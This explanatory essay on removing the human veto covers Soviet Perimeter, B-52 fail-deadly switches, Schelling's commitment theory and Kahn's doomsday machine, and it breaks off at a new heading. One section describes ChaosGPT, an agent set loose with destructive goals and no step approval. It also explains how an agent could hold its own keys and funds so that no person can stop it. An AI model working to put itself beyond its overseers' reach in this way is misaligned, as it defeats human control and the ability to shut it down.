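# Deliberately removing the human veto: dead-hand weapons and AI agents built to be unstoppable

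## What it means to remove the human veto

Nearly every dangerous machine has a way for a person to stop it. In a few cases, the builders have deliberately left this out, or tried to. The best-known examples are nuclear systems meant to retaliate after an attack has killed everyone authorized to give the order. Since 2023, individuals have also set AI programs loose with destructive orders, or configured them so that no person holds the keys needed to control them.

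The Soviet Union's retaliation system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985. The American nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair (1993) described how it would work in a crisis. The General Staff in Moscow would send a message activating a radio bunker about 40 miles to the south, where a small team would wait. If the bunker lost communication with Moscow and its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby, the equipment would assemble a launch order.

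In April 2023 an anonymous hobbyist gave a program built on a commercial chatbot model a list of goals that included destroying humanity. The hobbyist named the program ChaosGPT, chose the setting that let it act without asking permission at each step, and started it. It ran some web searches and posted a few times on Twitter.

The question to ask about both the dead-hand weapon and the AI agent is who can still stop them once they are running, even though the weapon could have killed hundreds of millions of people and the agent was close to a prank.

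### Arming, approving, aborting

The human veto is the power of a person to stop a system's action after someone has set it in motion and before it takes effect. It is easier to think about as three separate decisions. Arming means switching the system on, so that it can act at all. Approving means giving the go-ahead for a particular action when the moment comes. Aborting means calling the action off once it has the go-ahead, or once it has begun. A person can keep one of these and give up the others. (Refusing to arm is not strictly a veto, since nothing is in motion yet. But for some systems it is the last real choice anybody gets.)

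Approving and aborting both keep a person at the console, but they differ in what happens if that person does nothing. A bank that asks its customer to approve a large payment won't make the payment if the customer doesn't answer. If the bank instead pays at noon unless the customer objects, the money goes out even when the customer is asleep, abroad or dead. A designer who replaces an approval with an abort therefore weakens the safeguard considerably, even if the same officer stays in the same chair.

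A semi-automatic system automates some steps towards an action but leaves at least one to a person. Perimeter was semi-automatic on most accounts, but they differ on how much choice that person had. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that launch authority passes, at the last stage, to whoever is on duty in the bunker. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) that the crew "can" launch, stressing the word to make clear that they could also decline. In Blair's account, the crew has less to decide, since it carries out some mechanical procedures while the rest runs automatically. Thompson was not sure the difference would matter much in practice, since the officer would be alone underground with a checklist and every sign that his country had been destroyed. His doubt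 seems to apply to approval steps in general, because a person who has been trained to approve, and who has no information that would support refusing, has a fairly weak veto.

Approval can also come long before the event. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a War on the Rocks article by the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposes that a new American president choose in peacetime how to answer each of a range of possible attacks. In a crisis, the president could switch the system from manual to automatic, and it would then carry out the chosen response without further approval. The president still arms the system and, in a sense, still approves the response, but gives that approval months or years ahead, for an imagined attack.

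### The tram handle and the bomber

Another arrangement is the dead man's switch, a device that acts when a person stops giving a signal. War on the Rocks traces it to early twentieth-century electric trams in the United States. Steam locomotives had carried a fireman who could usually stop the train, but a tram driver might well be alone, so he had to hold down a spring-loaded handle. If he fainted, the handle rose, cut the power and applied the brakes.

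Engineers call this kind of design fail-safe, meaning that when something goes wrong, the machine ends up in a state that does little or no harm. Lawnmowers have it too. The blades of every walk-behind mower sold in the United States since 1982 must stop within three seconds after the user lets go.

In a fail-deadly design, by contrast, failure or loss of contact causes the harmful action. The mechanism need not differ, since a spring can close a circuit as easily as break one. Early B-52 bombers carried a device called the Special Weapons Emergency Separation System, known informally as the dead man's switch. Once armed, it would detonate the nuclear weapons on board if the crew was incapacitated and the aircraft fell below a set height. It was meant to ensure that enemy defences could not save a target merely by disabling the crew on the way there.

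The altimeter measured height, which was only a proxy for whether the crew were alive, just as pressure on the handle is only a proxy for the tram driver's condition. Such proxies can fail. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. His slumped body held the pedal down, so the emergency brake never came on, and the train derailed on a curve at high speed. Seven people died. Many railways now add a buzzer that the driver must answer every minute or so.

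A train designer can be this strict because demanding more proof that the driver is awake leads only to an occasional unnecessary stop. With a fail-deadly system, erring in either direction is harmful. If the system requires frequent signs of life, a broken radio may set off the weapons. This is a false trigger, meaning that the system fires when the event it was built to answer has not happened. If the system requires fewer signs of life, a real attack may go unanswered, which defeats its purpose.

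### Who has given up what

An automatic system acts without anyone's approval at the time, while an irrevocable system cannot be called back once it has started. People often confuse the two, but a system can be one without being the other. A central-heating boiler on a thermostat runs automatically all winter and still has an off switch. People may deliberate over launching a ballistic missile and turn the keys by hand, but they cannot recall it after launch. The phrase "no human in the loop" means that nobody has to approve the action. It leaves open whether anyone can abort it, and whether anyone is watching closely enough to do so.

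A human veto can be lost by accident or removed on purpose. The passengers at Waterfall lost their protection by accident when the brake did not come on, whereas the designers of the B-52 system planned for bombs to go off with no one left to object. Some cases fall between the two. A motorboat's kill cord runs from the helmsman to a switch and cuts the engine if he goes overboard, but some people fix the cord to the boat because it is more convenient. They remove the safeguard deliberately, though they don't want a runaway boat. These cases need different remedies. Better engineering helps against accidents and may help against laziness, but it does little about a builder who wants the veto gone.

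Finally, "nobody can stop it" sometimes means only that the operator can't. British prime ministers handwrite letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, with orders to follow if a nuclear attack destroys the government. A prime minister killed in that attack can no longer withdraw the order, but the commander who opens the letter can still disobey it. Similarly, a user who walks away from a running AI program has stopped exercising a veto, but the companies whose services the program depends on may each still have one. It is therefore useful to know who cannot stop a supposedly unstoppable system, and from what point.

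### Minutes of warning

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive. Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on the second strike, because a state that expects one has little to gain from attacking first.

But surviving missiles are no use without an order to fire them. Leaders fire nuclear weapons or hold them back through nuclear command and control, the military's term for the sensors, people, communications and procedures involved. An attacker might do better to target this system than the missiles. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill a state's leaders or cut them off before they can order retaliation. The Soviet Union feared one, and so did the United States. Blair (2014) reports that several once-secret American studies all concluded that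 a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the leadership in Washington and destroy its means of sending launch orders.

Short warning times make this worse. The first American radar network for spotting ballistic missiles gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records. Satellites improved on the radars from the early 1970s, but officers still have to check a warning and reach the president before he or she can decide. War on the Rocks quotes an estimate that an American president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, finds that American doctrine for warning forces in a particular region accepts possible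 false warnings to gain time to alert them.

A government that fears decapitation can respond in several ways, each with a different effect on the veto. It can launch on warning, firing before the incoming missiles land, which leaves the decision with the leader but allows only minutes to make it, based on sensor data. It can delegate launch authority in advance, which gives the veto to more people, further down the chain of command. Blair writes that successive American presidents did this, granting conditional authority to senior and mid-grade generals and admirals. Or it can automate. According to Blair, Soviet political culture was too centralised to tolerate delegation, and Moscow dug deep command bunkers, built its "dead hand" and also adopted launch on warning.

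If Blair is right, leaders who would not trust their own generals with the decision to launch were prepared to leave most of it to a machine. That seems odd, though perhaps less so from the Kremlin's side, because a general with launch authority could use it at any time, while the apparatus could do nothing until the General Staff had switched it on.

### What an AI agent runs on

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. By itself, it only answers. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to repeatedly choose and take actions towards a goal. The program gives the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model writes the next step, such as a web search, a piece of code or a payment. Ordinary software carries out that step and adds the result to the record. This cycle can repeat many times without a person reading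 any of it. Some agent programs pause for approval before each step. If the owner switches the pause off, as ChaosGPT's owner did, the agent no longer needs approval to act. The owner can still abort by closing the program, but only if they are watching it.

To keep running, an agent needs a model, a computer, money and accounts. The model may be one that a company provides over the internet, or a copy that anyone can download. The computer may be a laptop or a rented machine in a data centre. Somebody has to pay for the electricity or the rent, and for each use of the model if a company supplies it. The agent usually needs accounts for things like email, social media and payments to affect anything outside its own computer.

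An AI agent usually depends on several companies that can stop it. The model company can refuse service, the data centre can switch off the machine, a bank can freeze a card, and a social network can close an account. An owner who wanted an agent beyond anyone's reach would have to get around each of them. Using a downloaded model, for instance, removes the model company's control, but the model still has to run on somebody's hardware. Builders have gone furthest with money. Control of a cryptocurrency account rests on a secret key, a long number that allows whoever has it to spend the funds. If only the program can use the key, the person who started the agent can no longer cut off its funds. An agent that holds its own keys and money in this way, and can pay for its own continued operation without a human, is called a self-sovereign agent. The term slightly overstates the agent's independence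 as long as it rents its computer from a company that can end the service.

The table below compares four actual systems and two general types, ordered from easiest to hardest to stop. One type is the agent that holds its own keys. The other is the ideal doomsday machine, a hypothetical weapon that fires automatically on a set event and that, by definition, not even its builders can disarm.

| Case | What sets off the action | Can the operator stop it? | Can anyone else? |
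|---|---|---|---|
| Tram handle | The driver lets go, and the tram brakes | Yes, by letting go | Rarely necessary, since losing the driver normally stops the tram |
| ChaosGPT | The user's instructions, with no approval at each step | Yes, by closing the program | Yes: the model company, and for its posts the social network |
| Agent that holds its own keys | Its starting instructions; it then pays its own way | Not by withholding money or keys | Often: whoever supplies the computer, the model or the accounts |
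| Perimeter | Signs of a nuclear attack and dead lines to Moscow, once armed | The leaders can, while they are alive and in contact | The bunker crew, though accounts differ on how free it is to refuse |
| B-52 system | The armed aircraft falls below a set height with its crew incapacitated | Only before the crew is incapacitated | No |
| Ideal doomsday machine | The event its builders chose in advance | No | No |

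## Why giving up a choice can strengthen a threat

Having more options is usually better, and a government that can call off its own retaliation is probably safer most of the time than one that can't. The case for removing the human veto rests on an exception, which the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described as a paradox in *An Essay on Bargaining*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, then kept seeing people use it during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

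In one of his examples, a buyer wants a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows this. Announcing that he won't go above $16,000 does the buyer little good, because the seller expects him to give in. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with somebody else that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

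The buyer gained by making some of his own options worse. His bet is a commitment device, an arrangement in which an actor removes or penalises its own later options to change what others, or its later self, will do. An automatic retaliation system is also a commitment device, but the stakes are much higher.

### A threat worked backwards

Suppose a defender wants to prevent an attack. The attacker first decides whether to attack. If it does, the defender decides whether to retaliate. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

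| What happens | Defender gets | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | −10 | +1 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −12 | −100 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting with the last decision and reasoning back to the first. The defender decides last. After an attack, the defender gets −12 if it retaliates and −10 if it does nothing, because retaliation repairs none of the damage and brings more. So the defender does nothing. The attacker can predict this, so it attacks, because attacking gets it +1 and not attacking gets it 0.

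The defender can promise beforehand to retaliate, but the promise doesn't change the payoffs. After an attack, the defender will still prefer −10 to −12. The promise is therefore not a credible threat, meaning one that its target believes is likely enough to be carried out.

Suppose the defender installs a machine that retaliates automatically and that nobody can switch off. This removes the middle row of the table. The attacker must now choose between 0 and −100, so it stays at home. The defender gets 0 instead of −10 because it gave up an option that it would certainly have used. If all goes well, the machine never fires and the defender never suffers the extra 2 points of damage from retaliating.

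The attacker can be deterred without being certain of retaliation. If it puts the chance at p, it expects (1 − p) − 100p from attacking, which falls below zero once p is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. This weakens the case for the machine, because a defender without one may still deter the attacker if there is a small chance that its leaders would retaliate out of rage or duty. Automation looks indispensable in the game partly because everyone in it is assumed to know that the defender is perfectly cool-headed. How much an automatic system adds to what real people already believe about a threat is an empirical question, which researchers have studied with surveys.

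A defender can also change its payoffs without a machine. Suppose its president promises retaliation on television, and voters would punish a retreat enough to lower the payoff of doing nothing from −10 to −13. Retaliating still gives −12, so the president would retaliate, and the attacker knows it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) calls this tying hands and contrasts it with sinking costs, where a leader shows resolve by spending in advance, for example on mobilising troops. If the defender instead spends 5 on a bunker, it gets −15 for doing nothing after an attack and −17 for retaliating, so it still prefers to do nothing. The spending may show the attacker how much the defender cares, but it doesn't commit the defender to retaliating.

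Martin (2010) observed in *International Institutions* that scholars of international relations had often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them. A single measure can still do both. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation costs money whatever happens next and also makes fighting more attractive by raising the chance of winning. Leaders can bluff in his model but never do in Fearon's. An automatic retaliation system is also expensive, but it deters because the adversary believes it takes the decision to retaliate away from someone. Without that belief, an adversary who sees a costly bunker learns only that the state has spent the money.

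A political penalty can't frighten a dead leader. After a decapitation strike, the defender might be willing to retaliate but have nobody to give the order. A surviving officer with delegated authority can give it and still keep a veto. Schelling's argument provides a reason to remove the officer's choice as well, but only where the officer might decline. These two reasons for building a dead hand are easy to confuse, but a state that worries only about losing its leaders has not yet made the case for removing the veto.

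### What the adversary must know, believe and be able to do

In the worked game, the attacker knows about the machine, believes it will work, and has time to hold back. A real commitment can fail to deter if any of these conditions is missing.

The device can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. If the defender installs its machine in secret, the attacker still expects to gain 1 and attacks. The machine fires, the attacker gets −100 and the defender gets −12, so both end up worse off than if the defender had built nothing. Schelling described a commitment the other side can't see as a needless surrender of flexibility. Even an announcement may not be enough. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling recalled that China made a serious attempt in 1950 to warn the Americans against occupying all of North Korea. Whether they never received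 the warning or didn't believe it, the Americans kept advancing towards the Chinese border.

The adversary also has to believe that nobody can undo the commitment. Schelling noticed that the house buyer's bet can be undone. The seller can offer the person holding the bet a small sum to release the buyer, and if that person refuses, the house sells for $16,000 and he gets nothing. The bet therefore only moves the negotiation to someone else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach. The retaliation machine has a similar problem. Once an attack has happened, cancelling the retaliation would save the defender 2 and the attacker 101, so both sides would want to find any off switch that exists.

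A defender has good reason to tell the world that the machine has no off switch and secretly fit one. The attacker can see this, and it is hard to prove that a switch doesn't exist. How much the suspicion matters depends on what the attacker stands to gain. In the game as given, attacking makes sense only if the attacker is more than 99% sure that there is a working switch and that the defender would use it. If the attack were worth 50 to the attacker instead of 1, being about 67% sure would be enough.

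A threat made only in words is even weaker. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling remarked that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to reach Washington at the time. He granted that the performance might have intimidated somebody, but thought the American government should rely on something better.

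Timing can ruin an otherwise good commitment. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where each offer binds the sender as soon as he signs it but the other learns of it only when it arrives. Both may sign final offers that are incompatible before either sees the other's letter. Announcing the device early does not fully solve the problem, because the person under threat may try to act before the commitment takes hold. For example, an adversary who hears that a retaliation system will be ready in a year has until then to act.

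Finally, the adversary must be able and willing to do what the threat demands. A government that can't control its own commanders may fail to prevent an attack it doesn't want. Schelling wrote that it would not be crazy for the United States to bind itself to carry out a terrible threat if the Soviet leaders were sure to understand the consequences and "would have control over themselves". He added that it would be hard to keep them from expecting the Americans to reconsider.

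Whether certain retaliation deters an attacker depends on what the attacker expects to happen if it holds back. In the worked game, peace gives the attacker 0. If it comes to believe the defender is about to strike first, it expects −150 from waiting. Attacking and suffering certain retaliation gives it −100, so it prefers to attack, even though the machine works as designed. The Greek general Xenophon seems to have understood this problem. Schelling recounts that when Xenophon had to charge a hill, he left the enemy a way to escape. When he expected an attack, he placed his own men with their backs to an impassable ravine and wanted the enemy to think it could retreat easily in every direction.

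### When both drivers throw out the steering wheel

The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves first is humiliated. If only one driver swerves, he scores −1 and the other scores 1. If they crash, each scores −100. When one driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other can see, the other must either swerve and score −1 or crash and score −100, so he swerves.

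In Schelling's essay, a driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other driver has to yield once he realises this. Schelling compared the situation to the legal doctrine of last clear chance, which holds a party responsible for an accident if that party could still have prevented it when the other no longer could. By committing itself, one side deliberately leaves the last clear chance to the other.

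The tactic goes badly wrong if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, since each move made sense only if the other driver could still steer. Schelling's example of crossed letters has the same problem, and he thought fear of this outcome would itself discourage people from committing.

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford published a formal model of commitment in bargaining. Two bargainers make demands, and if the demands are incompatible, each decides whether to stand firm or back down. Backing down carries a penalty, and each bargainer learns only his own. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises the result. When a high penalty is unlikely, and commitments are therefore likely to be weak, every equilibrium of the model (a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own) includes some possibility of disagreement.

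The reason seems to be that a bargainer loses little if a weak commitment fails, because he can still back down. If it holds, he probably wins, because the other side's commitment probably hasn't held. Both sides therefore try, and occasionally both commitments hold and neither side can back down. If each attempt had a 10% chance of holding, independently of the other, this would happen one time in a hundred. That risk may be tolerable when people are haggling over a house, but it is much harder to accept when deadlock means war.

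A driver without a steering wheel goes straight whatever the other driver does, whereas a dead-hand system fires only if the other side attacks. As Schelling's essay points out, a player in a game of deterrence gains nothing by simply fixing its move in advance. It has to commit to one response if attacked and another if not. Two countries with perfect retaliation systems could therefore live in peace indefinitely. But if one system fires by mistake, the other will respond as it would to a deliberate attack.

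### A threat that leaves something to chance

An ideal retaliation machine does nothing until it is triggered, then retaliates in full. But even a small chance of disaster can deter, so a state may not need to threaten certain disaster. Schelling (1980) called threatening only a risk of disaster "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960.

He gives the example of a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The spoken threat is hard to believe, so the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. Every second at high speed carries some risk of a fatal crash, and the hitchhiker can end the risk by getting rid of the gun. The threat no longer depends on the hitchhiker believing that the driver would choose to crash, because a crash could happen without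 that choice.

Schelling then considers a car that is perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty. The driver can't create a moderate danger. He won't go to sixty, and the hitchhiker knows it, so the threat fails. An automatic system with a single trigger is rather like this car, except that a machine controls the accelerator.

Threatening a risk of war, rather than certain war, is also safer when the threat fails. An adversary may go ahead anyway, through stubbornness or because it has lost control of its own forces. If the state has bound itself to all-out war, the war follows, but if it has created only a one-in-twenty chance of war, Schelling observed, its odds of escaping are nineteen to one. An escape doesn't show that the threat was empty, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

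The drawback is that the threatener faces the danger too. Anything that reduces the risk to the threatener also reduces it for the adversary, and at some point the risk becomes too small to deter. Schelling also insisted that a state can't raise the risk just by announcing a higher probability. It has to do something that leaves both sides a little less in control.

Schelling thought that much of Cold War deterrence worked this way. The western garrison in Berlin included about 7,000 American soldiers, who could not have stopped the Soviet army. But they could die, Schelling wrote, and so make it very hard for the United States to stay out of the fighting. People called such forces a trip wire. Schelling thought they were more like a series of wires, each attached to some chance of a general war, than a single wire that either works or doesn't. No machine was necessary, and the president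 kept the power to decide at every stage but couldn't guarantee that events would stay under control.

The same book contains a formula for threats that may go off by accident, like a guard dog that bites an innocent visitor. Let π be the probability that the threatener carries out the threat if the other side refuses to comply. Schelling assumed that the chance of an accident rises in proportion, so he wrote it as απ, where α measures how accident-prone the arrangement is. If success is worth 1 to the threatener and carrying out the threat costs it Y, the threat is worth making only if

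(1 − απ) − απY > 0, or in other words π < 1 / (α(1 + Y)).

That sets an upper limit on π. There is also a lower limit, since π must be large enough to deter, and Schelling advises staying barely above it. If α or Y is too large, the upper limit falls below the lower one and no threat of this kind is worth making.

In principle, a designer could apply this to a retaliation machine by giving it a one-in-fifty chance of retaliating when the alarm goes off. The attacker in the worked game would expect 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02 and would still be deterred, while only one false alarm in fifty would end in disaster. But if the attack were worth 5 to the attacker instead of 1, the attacker would expect 2.9 and go ahead. A designer who isn't sure how much the adversary values an attack will therefore be tempted to raise the odds of retaliation, which also raises the risk of accidental disaster.

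### The price of a false trigger

Schelling's advice for making a threat credible also makes accidents harder to avoid. He argued that a threat should leave as little room for judgment as possible, because if the terms are vague, both sides will look for an excuse not to apply them. The trigger should be a visible act, even if that act is an arbitrary sign, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. But an arbitrary sign is only a proxy and can mislead, as the pedal did at Waterfall. An officer who may use judgment can notice that something looks wrong and refuse to fire, but the adversary can then hope that he will refuse, which makes the threat less credible.

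The invented numbers from the worked game roughly illustrate this trade-off. Suppose the chance of an attack over, say, a year is 5% without the machine and 1% with it, and the defender loses 100 if the machine triggers falsely, because the adversary would retaliate with full force.

Without the machine, an attack costs 10, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. With the machine, an attack costs 12, since retaliation follows, and the expected loss from attacks is 0.01 × 12 = 0.12. False triggers come on top of that. If their probability over the same year is q, they add 100q. The machine pays only if

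0.12 + 100q < 0.5, which means q < 0.0038.

So the chance of a false trigger has to be below about 0.38% a year, or roughly one in 263. This calculation ignores the small chance of an attack and a false trigger in the same year. The figures don't describe any real system, but they help show which assumptions matter most.

| Assumption | Chance of attack, without and with the machine | Cost of an attack, unanswered and answered | Cost of a false trigger | Machine pays if false triggers are rarer than |
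|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% and 1% | 10 and 12 | 100 | 0.38% |
| Machine deters less | 5% and 3% | 10 and 12 | 100 | 0.14% |
| Machine hardly deters | 5% and 4.5% | 10 and 12 | 100 | Never pays |
| Quiet period | 1% and 0.2% | 10 and 12 | 100 | 0.08% |
| Dangerous period | 20% and 4% | 10 and 12 | 100 | 1.52% |
| False trigger is ten times worse | 5% and 1% | 10 and 12 | 1,000 | 0.04% |
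| Attack is as bad as a false trigger | 5% and 1% | 100 and 102 | 100 | 3.98% |

A machine that hardly deters attacks isn't worth having, even if it never malfunctions, because any attack that does come will cause greater losses. With the starting loss estimates, the machine has to bring the chance of attack below about 4.2% to be worth having.

The last row probably explains much of the actual disagreement. Someone who believes a nuclear first strike would destroy the country anyway will consider an attack about as bad as a false trigger, and can accept false triggers about ten times as often as in the starting case. A critic who thinks an attack might be limited, or that survivors would still have much to lose, gets a far stricter limit on false triggers from the same formula.

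The rows for quiet and dangerous periods show why a designer might leave the system off and arm it only in a crisis. Blair reports that the Soviet General Staff would have done this with Perimeter. The precaution is sensible, but perhaps less effective than the table implies, because q is unlikely to stay the same in a crisis. Schelling thought that accidental war becomes more likely in a crisis, for both human and mechanical reasons. Forces are on alert, people expect the worst, and an ambiguous signal looks more like an attack.

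A small yearly risk also adds up. If the chance of a false trigger were exactly 0.38% every year, the level at which the machine only just breaks even in this calculation, its owners would run about an 11% risk of starting a war by mistake within thirty years. The calculation counts only the defender's losses. A false trigger would also kill people in the other country, who had attacked nobody, and in any third countries that the fallout reached. Including those deaths makes the limit on q stricter.

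If the adversary builds a similar machine, each country is at risk from malfunctions in both. In the starting case, a second, equally unreliable machine would roughly double the chance that one of them starts a war.

The real numbers would be hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor or a radio fails, but not nearly as easily how often a system will misread a situation that nobody thought of. The effect on the adversary is even harder to estimate, because when no attack comes, it is difficult to tell whether the machine prevented one. This arithmetic isn't enough to decide whether a dead hand is wise, but it does show that an argument for one needs more than the claim that it would deter an attack.

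### Adversaries, later selves and partners

The commitments discussed so far are meant to influence an adversary, but people also use commitments to control their own later behaviour or to reassure someone they want to work with. The veto has a different role in each case.

*The Art of Commitment* describes two military orders directed largely at a country's own side. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any later order to stop as false. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that, in an attack, any suggestion that Switzerland would not fight was enemy propaganda. Schelling thought the purpose was mainly discipline and morale, though such orders might also help deter an invader. They can also be dangerous, because they instruct soldiers to disbelieve even a genuine order to surrender that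 the government had good reason to give.

A commitment meant to bind one's later self can work even if it is secret. The Swiss order would have strengthened Swiss soldiers' resolve even if no German had heard of it. Similarly, a hidden retaliation machine makes little sense as a threat but may make sense as a way to steady its owners. Some people have defended Perimeter on those grounds. Restraining a later self doesn't always require removing its veto. If leaders are likely to act too hastily, a delay or a second signature may be enough, and both add chances to stop.

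A partner who lends money or signs a contract wants to know that the other party can't change the terms afterwards. Schelling points out that the law gives companies a "right" to be sued, without which nobody could safely lend to them. He also imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, but he remains captive because he could change his mind once free, and the two might find no way to make the promise binding.

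A promise differs from a threat in who can safely have the power to cancel it. A threat is worthless if the adversary can release the defender from it, because the adversary will do so. But a partner can safely have the power to cancel a promise that protects them. For example, a lender can forgive a loan that the borrower can't cancel alone, and this doesn't weaken the contract. So a person who wants to reassure partners has to give up the power to interfere alone, but can keep an off switch that works only when all the partners agree.

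## The doomsday machine as a thought experiment

The most extreme commitment device discussed during the Cold War was a machine that would respond to an attack by killing everyone on earth, including its owners. As far as anyone knows, no country has built one. Strategists and philosophers found the idea useful because it let them set aside the usual doubt about whether anyone would carry out a threat, and ask whether making the threat was worthwhile and morally right.

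### A bomb that stays at home

The idea goes back to *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), an American radio discussion held soon after President Truman ordered work on the weapon. Hans Bethe, one of the four speakers, warned that hydrogen bombs would fill the air with radioactive carbon. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the wartime atomic project, replied that it would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs to endanger life that way, but that someone could deliberately build a far more dangerous one.

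A hydrogen bomb releases neutrons, and most elements become radioactive when they absorb them. If the bomb contained a suitable element, the explosion would produce radioactive dust that circled the earth and settled everywhere over several years. Szilard estimated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough to kill everyone. He didn't name the element, but by that autumn people were talking about cobalt. The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950) reported that the New York Times had asked whether a "Hydrogen Cobalt Bomb" could destroy the human race. A physicist named Arnold had challenged Szilard's claim, and the Crimson concluded that nobody could build a big enough bomb, at least for the time being.

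Szilard was more interested in the threat than in the explosion. A bomb like this doesn't have to reach the enemy, so it can be too heavy for any aircraft to carry. Poisoning just one country would depend on the winds, which led the chemist Harrison Brown to remark that killing everyone would be easier than killing only some people, and Szilard agreed. He imagined the Soviet Union, close to losing a ten-year war, warning the Americans that it would kill everybody if they came any further. He thought the Americans would have to stop, and that a country with such bombs would be "invincible".

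Brown asked whether any nation would do it. Szilard said he didn't know, but he doubted that anyone would risk ignoring the threat. In his version, then, a person still has to decide to end the world, and the threat works only because the other side can't be sure they would refuse.

### Kahn's computer

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn described a doomsday machine that would act without a human decision (excerpted in Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, 2014). Kahn was a strategist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military. He imagined that for $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It might sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set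 it off.

Kahn called the device almost a caricature. Many people at the time assumed that any nuclear war would be immediate, total and impossible to stop, and some took comfort from this because they thought nobody would start such a war. Anyone who believed that certain and total destruction was the best deterrent ought to have wanted Kahn's machine, but he found that almost nobody did.

According to a paper from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped found, he held that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A doomsday machine does well on most of these six criteria.

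The machine is certainly frightening, though perhaps not much more so than an ordinary nuclear arsenal to a leader who expects to die either way. It is inexorable because an attacker can't stop it by bribing, killing or persuading anyone. Kahn's rule about five explosions is easy to understand, which helps make the machine persuasive. But an adversary would still have to believe that a government had agreed to kill its own population and had kept no secret off switch.

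Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's at RAND, recalls in a book excerpt published by WTTW that Kahn thought the device would cost relatively little because its owner wouldn't have to send it anywhere. Szilard had noticed the same advantage. In the 1950 broadcast, he estimated that an arms race would soon cost the United States $40 billion a year, much of it for moving people out of the coastal cities. By comparison, the machine would require a single payment of $10 billion.

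The risk of accidents is harder to judge. Requiring five explosions protects against one stray bomb or one faulty sensor. Kahn noted that coding errors were "an important technical consideration". But in a longer version of the passage, reproduced on the site Quotewise, he credited the machine with minimising the probability of accidents and miscalculations. He may have been thinking mostly of the adversary, who would be very careful around such a machine. But even a one-in-a-million chance of a coding error is hard to accept when the error would kill everyone.

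Kahn rejected the machine because it is not controllable. If deterrence fails, he wrote, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He thought it would still not be controllable enough if the country's leaders made the decision instead of a computer, because no government would spend billions to give a few individuals that much power over the whole world. Restoring the human veto lets somebody decide whether to fire, but the weapon would still kill everybody if they did.

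Kahn also lists inexorability and controllability as requirements, which are difficult to combine. The owner needs an easy way to cancel the threat in order to control it, but a threat that its owner can easily cancel is not inexorable.

### Criminal codes and homicide pacts

The first machine deters only a direct attack. To deter lesser offences, Kahn imagined a Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, whose computer would be well informed about world affairs. The United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation.

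The Soviet Union would then hurry to build its own machine and publish its own code. Kahn expected the two codes to conflict immediately, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine. This is Schelling's problem of two drivers who both throw out their steering wheels, except that doomsday machines would also kill everyone else.

With the more modest Homicide Pact Machine, an attack would automatically lead the two countries to destroy each other with their own weapons, but people elsewhere would have a better chance of surviving. Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. Its main advantage was that nobody would be killed by their own country's equipment, which policymakers seemed to care about more than intellectuals did. He considered the pact dangerous because it no longer struck some people as bizarre.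 A country that relies on certain mutual destruction already has something close to a homicide pact, even without a computer.

Kahn believed that most leaders would rather surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy a doomsday machine. He had once worried that mentioning the idea would lead some colonel to write an official requirement for one, but everybody he spoke to found it unacceptable. He thought the main reason, apart from morality and politics, was that both superpowers were doing too well to gamble everything. That is only partly reassuring, because Szilard's example was a country about to lose a war, and a government in that position has much less to protect.

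### The machine nobody had heard of

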